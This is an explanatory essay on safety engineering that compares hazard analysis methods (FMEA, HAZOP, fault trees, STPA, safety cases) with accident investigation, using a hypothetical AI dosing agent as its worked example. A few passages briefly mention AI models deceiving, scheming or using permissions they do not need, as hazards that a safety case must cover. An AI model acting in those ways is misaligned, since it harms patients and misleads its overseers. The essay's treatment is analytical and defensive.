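# Finding design flaws before an accident and investigating accidents afterwards: what each can establish

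## What separates a design flaw, a near miss and an accident?

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from injuring people, destroying property or polluting the environment. Safety engineers use pre-incident analysis to work out how a design might cause harm before anyone is hurt, and postmortem investigation to find out what caused an event after something has gone wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine use both methods, and people who build or regulate artificial intelligence have begun to borrow from them as AI systems take on work in which a wrong action can hurt someone.

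The vocabulary is unsettled. *Comparison of some selected methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2004) reviewed fourteen methods and found no common agreement on the field's concepts, with "cause" especially disputed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reported that there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

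### A dosing agent and its check

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, reads a patient's record and sets the dose for an infusion pump. An automatic check compares each dose with the patient's weight and approves it before the pump starts. The agent and the check both take the weight from the same field in the record. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

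Suppose the field holds a weight in pounds, but both programs expect kilograms. The agent calculates a dose more than twice the right size, and the check passes it because it uses the same wrong weight. Neither program has malfunctioned. The same problem can occur without a typing error, because a weight that was correct at admission can be much too high three weeks later if the patient has lost weight through illness.

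| Term | Meaning | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural flaw | A property of the design that can let harm through even when every part works as specified | Agent and check take the weight from one field |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | An approved overdose stands ready on the pump |
| Incident | An event in which the system did something unsafe, whether or not harm followed | The agent sets an overdose and the check approves it |
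| Near miss | An incident in which harm was possible but did not occur | After the approval, a nurse notices the dose and stops the pump |
| Accident | An incident in which harm occurred | The overdose injures the patient |
| Precursor | An earlier event that went part of the way along the path a later accident took | A month before the injury, a clerk finds another patient's weight in pounds and corrects it |

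Whether a hazard ends in an accident depends partly on things outside the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when it meets a worst-case set of conditions in the environment. A chemical plant may release toxic material on a day when the wind keeps it away from the town. The release is still a hazard, and engineers can control it, unlike the wind. Leveson and Thomas exclude states that a system has to enter to do its job, such as flight for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight might crash.

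Other authors define these terms differently. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use a standard engineering definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which is broad enough to include the shared weight field itself. Wei and Heim also treat flaws as hazards, meaning conditions that exist before any event, and use "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm for an "AI incident" and classes potentially harmful events as "AI hazards". So Wei and Heim would count it as an incident when the nurse stops the pump in time, but the OECD would class it as a hazard. Anyone comparing two tallies of AI incidents has to know which definition each one uses.

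Whether an event is a near miss or an accident can depend on which harms are counted. In 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out in flight. According to Thomas's *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (2013), part of the floor collapsed and severed the control cables and hydraulics that ran along it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had earlier decided to teach himself to fly with only the engines. He landed, and nobody died. If only deaths count, this was a near miss. But Thomas defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and counts property damage as a loss, so by that definition it was an accident. Under either definition, the design flaw was that the pilot's normal means of control shared one path, so a single collapse could sever them.

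Unlike the other terms in the table, "precursor" can be applied with certainty only in hindsight. When a clerk corrects a weight recorded in pounds, the mistake looks like a clerical slip. It can be identified as a precursor only after a later patient is harmed in the same way.

### Flaws, broken parts and mistakes

A structural flaw, such as the shared field, can't be fixed by repairing a part, because no part is broken. If the checking program crashed instead and every dose went through unchecked, an engineer could restart it and restore the hospital's protection.

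Leveson and Thomas collect real cases of this kind, including two in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander needed its engines to slow its descent. As its landing legs deployed, sensors on them gave false signals, which was normal for the sensors but not mentioned in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In the other case, an airliner's software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed showed that the aircraft had landed. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, the software did not receive those signs, and the aircraft ran off the end.

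Sometimes a part breaks and the design makes things worse. Two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Fans and valves were supposed to remove the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards. The dosing system could fail in the same way if one wrong number got past several of its safeguards.

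Users' mistakes are harder to separate from design flaws, because a design can lead users to make them. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals last in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it brakes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but none of these would have supplied the missing cue.

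In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen noted that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. But he pointed out that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. He added that if an extra safety measure had removed the "root cause", another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. A nurse who types pounds into a field for kilograms has made a mistake, and the hospital may be right to retrain her, but the next wrong weight, from whatever source, will still get past both the agent and the check.

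*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar sorting. It separates system factors (choices made in training and design), contextual factors (the task, tools and information an agent encounters in use) and what it calls cognitive errors (faults in how the agent interprets information or chooses an action). The shared field is then a system factor, the wrong weight in the record is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to query an implausible weight is a cognitive error. All three may contribute to one overdose. The paper acknowledges that the line between system and contextual factors can blur, and recommends using whichever category best helps to identify a remedy.

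### From one design to many outcomes, and from one outcome to many causes

An analyst who studies the dosing system in advance has one design and several possible outcomes. A weight that is too high leads to an overdose, and one that is too low leads to a dose too weak to work. A nurse may intervene, or may have no reason to. Because none of this has happened yet, the analyst works from design documents, code, requirements, operating procedures, test results, and assumptions about the hospital where the system will run. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers justify putting an aircraft into service by the design decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough on their own.

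An investigator starts from a known outcome and looks for its cause. If a patient has collapsed during an infusion, the cause could be a wrong weight, a faulty pump, an interaction with another drug, or the illness itself. The guide to FRAM, a method for modelling how the functions of a system affect one another, describes the usual procedure as tracing developments backwards from the observed outcome and using counterfactual reasoning, in which X counts as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it.

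Unlike the analyst, the investigator has traces of something that happened. For an incident with an AI agent, Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. These exist only if somebody kept them. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain it for investigators. In the hospital case, a later correction to the weight field could erase the most important fact unless the system stored the old value.

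Design analysis and accident investigation differ in whether the accident they study is hypothetical or real, which the direction of a diagram doesn't reliably show. Sklet describes two common types of diagram. A fault tree starts with an accident, the "top event", and works back through the combinations of failures, errors and normal events that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initiating event and works forward, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works or fails. Analysts draw fault trees for accidents that have never happened, to estimate how probable they are, and investigators can mark the path of a real accident on an event tree.

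### Three claims about one flaw

People who say that the shared weight field is dangerous may mean that the flaw exists, that it could cause harm, or that it caused a particular harm.

An engineer can show that the flaw exists without involving a patient, either by reading the code and finding that the agent and the check query the same field, or by putting a wrong weight into a test record and watching the dose go through. A long record without accidents is weak evidence that there is no flaw. Rasmussen observed that where several defences back one another up, a breach of one has no immediate, visible effect, so people working with the system may not notice it. The check may have had no independent figure for the weight since it was installed, and nobody will notice as long as the recorded weights are right.

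Whether the flaw could cause harm depends on the hospital as well as the software. Wrong weights have to get into the record and stay there long enough for the agent to use them. The dose has to get past any safeguards between the check and the patient, such as a nurse or a limit built into the pump. The drug has to be one for which an error of that size matters. If the pump physically cannot deliver more than a safe maximum, the flaw still exists but cannot cause an overdose by this route, though a weight that is too low could still leave a patient undertreated. Reading the code does not show whether these conditions hold. Feakins and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and showing that harm is possible establishes only that its probability is above zero.

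The claim that the flaw caused this harm is about one patient on one day. To support it, an investigator needs the value in the field when the agent read it, the patient's true weight, the dose the pump delivered, and medical evidence that the dose did the damage. The investigator must also show that a check with its own source for the weight would have stopped the dose. A wrong weight could have caused the overdose without the shared field making any difference, for instance if the check was switched off that afternoon.

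Evidence for one claim makes the next more likely, so an investigator who knows about the shared field is right to look there early. But a well-documented flaw can't substitute for missing evidence about the patient. Proof that a flaw caused this harm would also prove that the flaw exists and can cause harm. A patient's collapse during an infusion doesn't provide that proof, because the collapse, on its own, is not evidence about the weight field.

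### When waiting for accidents is an acceptable way to learn

Accidents yield evidence that no analysis in advance can, but Rasmussen held that the value of analysing in advance depends on the hazard. He distinguished three strategies of risk control, which Sklet summarises for accident investigators, and tied them to the frequency and size of accidents. Rasmussen noted that frequency and size appear to vary inversely in a mature society, where people insist that larger losses be rarer.

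The *empirical strategy* suits frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work. Safety managers count injuries and lost working time, look for patterns and remove causes, and they can tell directly from the counts whether safety is improving. The *evolutionary strategy* suits occasional, medium-sized accidents, such as hotel fires, train collisions and aircraft crashes. Investigators study the latest major accident closely, and designers change the next generation of systems in response. The *analytical strategy* is for accidents so damaging that society will accept them only very rarely, with nuclear power as the standard case. Designers can't wait to learn from such accidents, because even one would be a catastrophe, so they have to rely on predictive models of how accidents unfold and how probable they are.

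Waiting for accidents is defensible when society can bear the loss from each one, and when people can recognise accidents and learn from them before the system changes too much for the lessons to apply. Rasmussen doubted that the second condition still held widely. He thought the fast pace of change made it necessary to reconsider his own categories, and he cited an estimate that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. He also warned that information technology was coupling systems so closely that the effects of a single decision could spread rapidly and widely.

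The choice is hard for the dosing agent. The agent harms patients one at a time, which suggests the empirical strategy. But patients on infusions are already ill, and if staff attribute an overdose to the illness, nobody counts it. One design may also run in many hospitals, so a flaw could harm patients in all of them before anyone connects the cases. Both points favour analysis in advance. In the analytical strategy, as Rasmussen describes it, designers install several functionally independent defences, verify from operating experience how often each one fails, and rely on the tiny probability that all of them fail together. An agent and a check that read the same field are not independent, and measuring their failure rates separately would not reveal this.

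## How can a flaw be found in a design before anyone is hurt?

Someone has to follow the data through the design to discover that the dosing agent and its check read the same field. Engineers have several step-by-step procedures for this, which begin in different places. *Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates bottom-up methods from top-down methods. In the first, the analyst takes each component and works out what happens if it fails, and in the second, the analyst starts with what the system should do and looks for anything that could prevent it. The starting point matters because analysts mostly find the kinds of flaw their worksheets prompt them to look for.

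### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a Finnish review of methods for nuclear control systems, sets out the usual order of work. The team draws a block diagram of the system and its functions, so that everyone has the same understanding of it. They list the ways each part can fail, which are its failure modes, and fill in a worksheet with the causes and effects of each one. Then they choose corrective actions and record them. Part of a worksheet for the dosing system might look like this:

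| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Calculates a wrong dose | Check rejects the dose and treatment starts late | Alert a pharmacist after each rejection |
| Check | Stops running | Doses reach the pump unchecked | Lock the pump until the check restarts |
| Pump | Runs too fast | Patient receives too much of the drug | Fit a flow sensor with an alarm |
| Weight field | Is empty | Agent cannot calculate a dose | Require a weight at admission |

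Every row is reasonable, but none reveals the flaw. A field that stores exactly what a clerk typed has not failed, even if the weight is wrong. A careful analyst might add a row for a wrong weight, but could easily write that the agent would set a wrong dose and the check would reject it. To fill in that row correctly, the analyst would have to ask where the check gets its weight. Rebstock notes more generally that bottom-up analysts consider each element independently, so they have trouble discovering interactions, especially unplanned ones.

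FMEA works best on parts that fail in familiar ways, such as motors and valves. Teikari points out that engineers know how hardware fails from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, but generally don't know the failure modes of software. They often can't see inside the software blocks they build with either, so they have to analyse the software by function. In the worksheet above, "calculates a wrong dose" covers a slipped decimal point, a confusion between two drugs and any other mistake an AI agent might make, and the analyst has no list of those mistakes to work from.

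### Hazard and operability study

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find out how a process might depart from its intended operation. The analyst divides the system into sections and pairs guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", with parameters such as flow or pressure. For example, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "increased flow". A team from several disciplines then discusses each deviation in meetings that can take several weeks. They record its consequences. If these include a possible accident, they also record the deviation's causes and the safeguards against it, judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and recommend changes if they are not.

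In the hospital, the team could apply the guidewords to the patient's weight. "No" means an empty field, "more" leads to an overdose, "less" to undertreatment, and "other than" might mean another patient's weight. The team does not need to start from a broken part, as the FMEA team does.

Teikari describes how a Korean project adapted HAZOP to software while developing a digital shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The engineers replaced the guidewords with a checklist of 20 questions and applied each to 19 software modules. Two questions concerned values "within range, but wrong" and values in incorrect physical units. Either would prompt a hospital team to consider a weight entered in pounds. The Korean team found that the module monitoring coolant flow handled an out-of-range sensor reading safely, but only after finishing its other operations, and suggested that it should react sooner.

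The team could still miss the dosing flaw when it lists safeguards. If a pharmacist says that the check would catch a wrong weight and nobody objects, the team will record the safeguard as adequate. The engineer who wrote the check would know that it wouldn't catch the error, which is a good reason to include that engineer in the discussion.

### Fault trees and the arithmetic of shared data

A fault tree works back from an accident to its possible causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) described the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is an updated version. The analyst writes down the accident, called the top event, and then identifies its immediate causes. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all are necessary. The analyst then breaks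 down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events that need no further division.

For the dosing system the top event is "a patient receives a harmful dose". Suppose it can happen in two ways:

- The weight in the record is wrong by enough to matter, in 5 of every 100,000 orders.
- The agent makes an error of its own, in 1 of every 1,000 orders, **and** the check misses it, which happens with 1 error in 100.

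The branch for the wrong weight needs no second event, and so has no AND gate, because the check approves these overdoses when it is working normally. Under one of NASA's rules for drawing fault trees, if a component's normal operation passes a fault along, the analyst must assume that the component operates normally, and may not assume a breakdown that happens to stop the fault.

Engineers use the finished tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Here one cut set is an agent error together with a miss by the check, and the other is a wrong weight alone. If a cut set contains only one event, the analyst knows before estimating any probability that the design has no working safeguard against that event.

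The probability that the agent makes an error and the check misses it is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per order. Adding the 0.00005 probability of a wrong weight gives 0.00006. Strictly, the analyst should subtract the chance of both happening on the same order, but that is only about one in two billion. If the hospital handles 200,000 orders a year, it can expect 12 harmful doses, 10 of them from wrong weights in the shared field.

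An analyst who assumes that the agent and the check fail independently would multiply their failure rates and get 0.00001 per order, or 2 harmful doses a year. Both failure rates are accurate, but the estimate leaves out 10 of the 12 doses.

The hospital can use the same arithmetic to compare repairs. Suppose a connected scale sends each patient's weight directly to the check instead of through the record, and the check then misses only 1 wrong weight in 100. Harmful doses from wrong weights would fall from 10 a year to 0.1.

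| Case | From wrong weights | From agent errors | Harmful doses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that assumes independence | Not counted | 2 | 2 |
| Actual design | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Better check, missing 1 agent error in 1,000, with the same field | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Independent weighing for the check | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Independent weighing, but 1 wrong weight in 10 has a cause that also spoils the weighing | 1.1 | 2 | 3.1 |

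A check that is ten times better at catching the agent's errors prevents fewer than two harmful doses a year, because it still uses the wrong weight. Weighing the patient prevents almost ten. The last row allows for a common-cause failure, which happens on a ward where both the clerk and the scale work in pounds, so the two weights agree but are both wrong.

NASA gives an example of how strongly common causes affect the result. Three redundant components each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the system fails only if all three do. If they fail independently, that probability is one in a billion. But if 1% of component failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing defect that inspectors missed, the probability is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times greater. Adding a fourth component with the same defect would not help. (NASA reserves "common-cause failure"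 for shared causes that the analyst has not drawn in the tree, and would give the weight field an event of its own, but either way the safeguards fail together.)

Even an analyst who knows about the wrong weights can underestimate the risk by entering the same failure under two names. NASA warns that the calculation then treats it as two separate failures. Suppose the agent's engineers call a wrong weight "incorrect weight input", the check's engineers call it "invalid patient data", and an AND gate joins the two events. The software multiplies the probability, 0.00005, by itself and predicts one such overdose in 400 million orders, or one in 2,000 years at this hospital. The true figure is ten a year.

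The input figures may also be unreliable, though the cut sets do not depend on them. The hospital would struggle to measure a rate of 5 dangerously wrong weights in 100,000 orders, because an audit of 10,000 orders would find an average of only 0.5. Teikari argues that engineers cannot estimate a failure probability for software as they can for hardware, because software is deterministic, and that they should use the tree only to look for logical errors. An agent's error rate of 1 in 1,000 reflects its performance on a particular mix of orders and could change when the hospital opens a children's ward.

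A fault tree also contains only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. NASA's rules require analysts to cut feedback loops out of the tree, so it poorly represents a system that keeps adjusting to its own results. Analysts generally leave out "errors of commission", in which a person does something other than what the procedure calls for, because they cannot put a limit on what that might be. An AI agent that can use many tools poses the same difficulty.

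### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method, from the idea that accidents can result from inadequate control of a system as well as from broken parts. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), STPA can help analysts anticipate causes such as flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

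The analyst lists the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the hospital, the loss is injury to a patient. One hazard is that the pump is ready to deliver a dose that is unsafe for the patient, and another is that the patient goes without a drug they need. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, for instance that the pump must never be ready to deliver an unsafe dose.

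The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of every controller, whether a person or a program, with arrows for the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. The agent sets a dose, the check approves it, the pump delivers it, and a nurse can stop the pump. Two arrows carry the patient's weight, one to the agent and one to the check, and both start at the same field in the record. No arrow runs from the pump or the patient back to either program.

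**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. The last applies only to continuous commands, such as the pump's delivery of the drug, which could stop early or run on after the dose is complete. The others give this table:

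| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets dose | Agent sets no dose when the patient needs the drug | Agent sets a dose that is unsafe for the patient's true weight | Agent sets the dose before staff correct a wrong weight |
| Check approves dose | Check refuses a safe dose that the patient needs | Check approves a dose that is unsafe for the patient's true weight | Check approves an urgent dose too late to help |
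| Nurse stops pump | Nurse leaves the pump running when the dose is unsafe | Nurse stops the pump when the patient depends on the drug | Nurse stops the pump after the harm has occurred |

Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes. This rule matters in the dosing example because the analyst has to write "true weight" and therefore ask how the check could obtain that value.

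To find **loss scenarios**, the analyst works back from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller might break down, follow a flawed procedure, or receive an unsafe command from another controller. It might also act on a wrong picture of the situation because the information it needs is false, late, misread or missing. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage after landing because the anti-skid system briefly lets the wheels stop turning, and the brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped. In the hospital, an 80-kilogram patient's weight is entered in pounds, as 176, and the check approves a dose for someone weighing 176 kilograms.

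The analyst can now list the feedback that the check lacks:

- a weight from any source other than the record;
- the unit of the recorded weight and the date when someone measured it;
- a report from the pump or a bedside monitor after approval, without which the check cannot withdraw its approval if the patient reacts badly.

Each gap suggests a requirement. The first, for example, requires the check to refuse any dose until it has the patient's weight from a source that the agent does not use. The table also shows that a check that refuses too often will keep patients from drugs they need, a harm that a fault tree for overdoses would not include.

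Leveson and Thomas do not let an analyst cross out an unsafe action on the grounds that a safeguard exists, so saying "the check would catch it" does not end the discussion the way it might in a HAZOP meeting. The resulting list is long and has no probabilities to rank it by. They also describe their categories of unsafe action as "provably complete", while Rebstock warns that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete set of questions or correct answers. Both can be right, because the categories may cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances. An analyst who has never considered that a plaster cast adds to a patient's weight will leave it out.

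The number of problems an analyst thinks of depends partly on the procedure. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, presents a more formal way of building loss scenarios and reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable than the older one and frequently exposes flaws that nobody knew about. It also has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA as a whole found all the causes that older methods found and many more. Leveson developed STPA and Thomas is one of its leading teachers. Teikari, though favourable, wanted more experience from independent users. Only a comparison with later accidents can show how often any of these methods misses real failures.

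The methods can also be combined. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power* (Williams and Clark, 2019) applies a fault tree to an invented but representative system that feeds water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. The ordinary tree gave 36 combinations of failures that would disable the system. Adding unsafe control actions from an STPA raised the number to 256, of which 100 involved no hardware failure. The new combinations were not assigned probabilities, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous the system is, but it does show how much an analyst can leave out by considering only hardware. The hospital could also use both methods, with STPA to find the missing feedback and a fault tree to find that the missing feedback accounts for 10 of the 12 harmful doses.

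### What an AI system's architecture reveals

None of these analyses required understanding how the agent calculates a dose. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, makes this point about the most capable AI models, whose inner workings are still a research problem. Hazards can arise from parts of the system around the model, such as filters, monitors, user checks and emergency procedures, which engineers can study directly. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, likewise argue that documents about a model alone are not enough to judge the risk of a system that contains it.

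An engineer with access to the code and configuration can establish several things about the dosing system before the agent handles a single order:

- **Permissions.** The access settings show whether the agent can write to one pump or to every pump in the hospital, and whether it can edit the patient records that the check relies on.
- **Shared data.** The database queries show which safeguards depend on the same information.
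- **Irreversible actions.** Staff can restore a changed record from a backup, but they cannot take a drug back out of a patient.
- **Missing stop conditions.** The code shows whether anything ends a run that is going wrong, such as a limit on the number of attempts.

A safeguard that works well can still fail if the design has no stop condition. Suppose the agent responds to each rejection by proposing another dose, with no limit on attempts. If every proposal is wrong and the check has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 attempts is about 63%. An engineer can find the missing limit without knowing why an agent might propose a hundred wrong doses.

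Engineers can use the architecture to put an upper bound on the harm, such as the pump's maximum rate, but not to predict how the agent will behave. They have to test the agent or watch it at work to learn how often it will miscalculate, whether it will question a weight of 176 kilograms for a frail patient, and whether it will use a permission it does not need, and tests have limits too.

That bound is only useful if the analyst can work out what the permissions allow. This is easy for an agent that can only set a dose between two limits, because its range of possible actions is small. Letting an agent write and run its own programs may add just one line to its list of permissions, but nobody can list everything that line allows. The safety of such an agent depends much more on how it behaves. Designers can reduce that dependence by narrowing the permission, even if they learn nothing new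 about the model.

### Safety cases and the choice of hazards

After the analysis, someone has to decide whether the system may go into use. In many industries the developer supports that decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They start it early in development and update it until the system goes out of service.

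A safety case for the dosing system might claim that it is safe enough for adult patients on the hospital's infusion wards. A narrower claim might be that a harmful dose can reach a patient only if the agent makes an error and the check misses it. The evidence would be the two test results, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The claim could be false even if both results are accurate, because it depends on the agent's errors and the check's misses being independent, which the tests didn't examine. A reviewer should therefore look for the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this reasoning missing from one proposed safety case for AI, which went directly from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

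Judging whether a design is "safe enough" also requires a standard. British regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner of a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, the hospital would struggle to justify not buying scales that prevent about ten harmful doses a year.

AI developers and researchers have adopted safety cases since 2024, but Feakins and colleagues object that these safety cases leave out much of the method. They think safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) focus on whether to deploy a finished model and include too little about the choices made while building it. They also find that these safety cases treat hazards inconsistently. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions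 of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues consider a broader range, including a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

Feakins and colleagues use goal misspecification as their test case. This is a mismatch between the objective that developers give a system and what they actually want, and safety researchers have long treated it as a hazard. It is unclear who decides when it counts as a hazardous event, and whether it must be able to cause billions of dollars in damage or occur in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming.

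Defenders of the AI work can reply that the field is new and that researchers still consider the choice of hazards an open problem. They can also say that the definition is deliberately narrow so that researchers can concentrate on the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that methods from older industries are still useful even though AI is new.

Their criticism seems right about definitions. Novelty explains why a list of hazards is incomplete, but it doesn't justify making a hazard depend on the size of the eventual loss. A hospital that recorded the shared field as a hazard only after an overdose had killed someone would defeat the purpose of looking in advance. The reply is stronger on scope, because researchers may reasonably restrict a safety case to catastrophes if they say so and nobody takes the result to mean that the system is safe in other respects.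 The critics also do not show how to produce a better list. Their worked example shows how to argue about two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by a model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, once someone has chosen them.

Mylius proposes STPA as a more systematic way to do the analysis behind a safety case. He notes that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured procedure for identifying hazards. Without one, he argues, the companies cannot be confident that they have missed nothing important. He recommends using STPA alongside their existing tests and capability thresholds, to check what those do not cover. To show that this need not take much effort, he cites a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and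 found several defects. Had they known of these earlier, they could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But those incidents had already happened, and it is easier to match a defect to a known incident than to predict a new one.

STPA does not fully settle which hazards to include. Mylius's demonstration, which covers an AI agent working inside a company, assumes that someone has already listed 18 hazards. STPA then provides a systematic way to find how each could arise. Mylius also suggests that language models could take over part of the analysis from human experts. That could make large analyses practical, but a model checking a design built around a similar model may miss the same things, which would be a common-cause failure in the analysis itself.

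Organisations need to track hazards after finding them. Those in older industries keep a hazard log, a running record of unresolved hazards, often linked to a system that assigns the work. Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers are well placed to keep such logs, since they already publish test results and accounts of known risks. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a public counterpart, a "hazard-aware system card" that records an AI system's safety and security history and gives each safety hazard its own identifier, much as security researchers number software vulnerabilities. Users could then tell whether two reports concern the same flaw and whether the developer has fixed it.

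For the dosing system, a useful log entry would name the hazard (an approved dose that is unsafe for the patient's true weight), its cause (the agent and the check read the weight from the same field), the person responsible and the planned repair. It would also state that the entry can be closed once an engineer has put a wrong weight into a test record and the check, using the weight from the scale, has refused the dose.

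## How much do analyses made in advance miss?

The hospital can check its analysis of the dosing system against its own incident reports, looking for failures that staff have reported but the analysts did not list. Researchers have made this comparison for several real medical processes to test whether an analysis is valid, meaning that it covers the failures that actually occur. They have also had separate teams analyse the same process to test whether the method is reliable, meaning that the results don't depend on who uses it.

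### Predicted and recorded failures in radiotherapy

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, studied how a hospital department planned a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy. A group of oncologists, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff worked through a map of the process and listed 63 failure modes. The department's incident log recorded 33 near misses in the same process over two and a half years. The group had missed 13 of them.

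Together the two lists contain 76 distinct failures, and Yang and colleagues report that FMEA missed 17% of them (13 of 76). But only the group had listed 43 of the 76 (57%), so a group could lower this miss rate by listing more hypothetical failures. The group missed 13 of the 33 failures known to have happened, or 39%, which better measures how often a real event would have surprised them.

The missed failures were mostly less serious. The group scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number. By this measure the 13 missed failures fell in the lower half of all failures, and their severity was significantly lower (p = 0.02). *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the same work, places the 13 in the middle half and reports that staff had logged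 three of them as severe or critical. The low average therefore doesn't rule out serious omissions.

### An estimate of what both lists missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tags in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of failures, with the group's list of predicted failures as the first catch and the incident log as the second.

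The group had listed 20 of the 33 logged failures, or 61%. If it also listed 61% of the failures that were not in the log, its 63 failures would be 61% of the total, and the total would be 63 × 33 / 20, or about 104. The two lists together contain 76 failures, which would leave about 28 in neither. This is an extrapolation from the published counts, not a finding of the study.

| | In the log | Not in the log | Total |
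|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the group | 20 | 43 | 63 |
| Not listed by the group | 13 | about 28 | about 41 |
| Total | 33 | about 71 | about 104 |

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that the group was as likely to think of a failure missing from the log as one in it. This is probably false, because people remember near misses they have seen, and a common failure is both more likely to enter the log and easier to think of. If the group found only 30% of the unlogged failures, about 100 would be on neither list. Staff may also log small slips that an analyst would not bother to list, which would have the opposite effect. If the group found 90% of the unlogged failures, only about 5 would be on neither list. Familiarity seems likely to be the stronger influence, which would make the estimate of 28 too low, but we can't confirm this from the counts alone.

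### Different teams, different lists

In 2009 two teams at separate teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the two analyses in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* According to Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, the teams mapped the process in similar ways, but few risks appeared on both lists, and the teams rated the severity of those risks differently.

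Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then tested the validity of the same two analyses in four ways:

- **Face validity.** A researcher shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and observed ward rounds, nurses and laboratories. The main steps she recorded matched the teams' maps.
- **Content validity.** The researchers asked 56 other health professionals to review the results, but only three replied. One consultant named failures that the teams had left out, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.
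- **Criterion validity.** The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.
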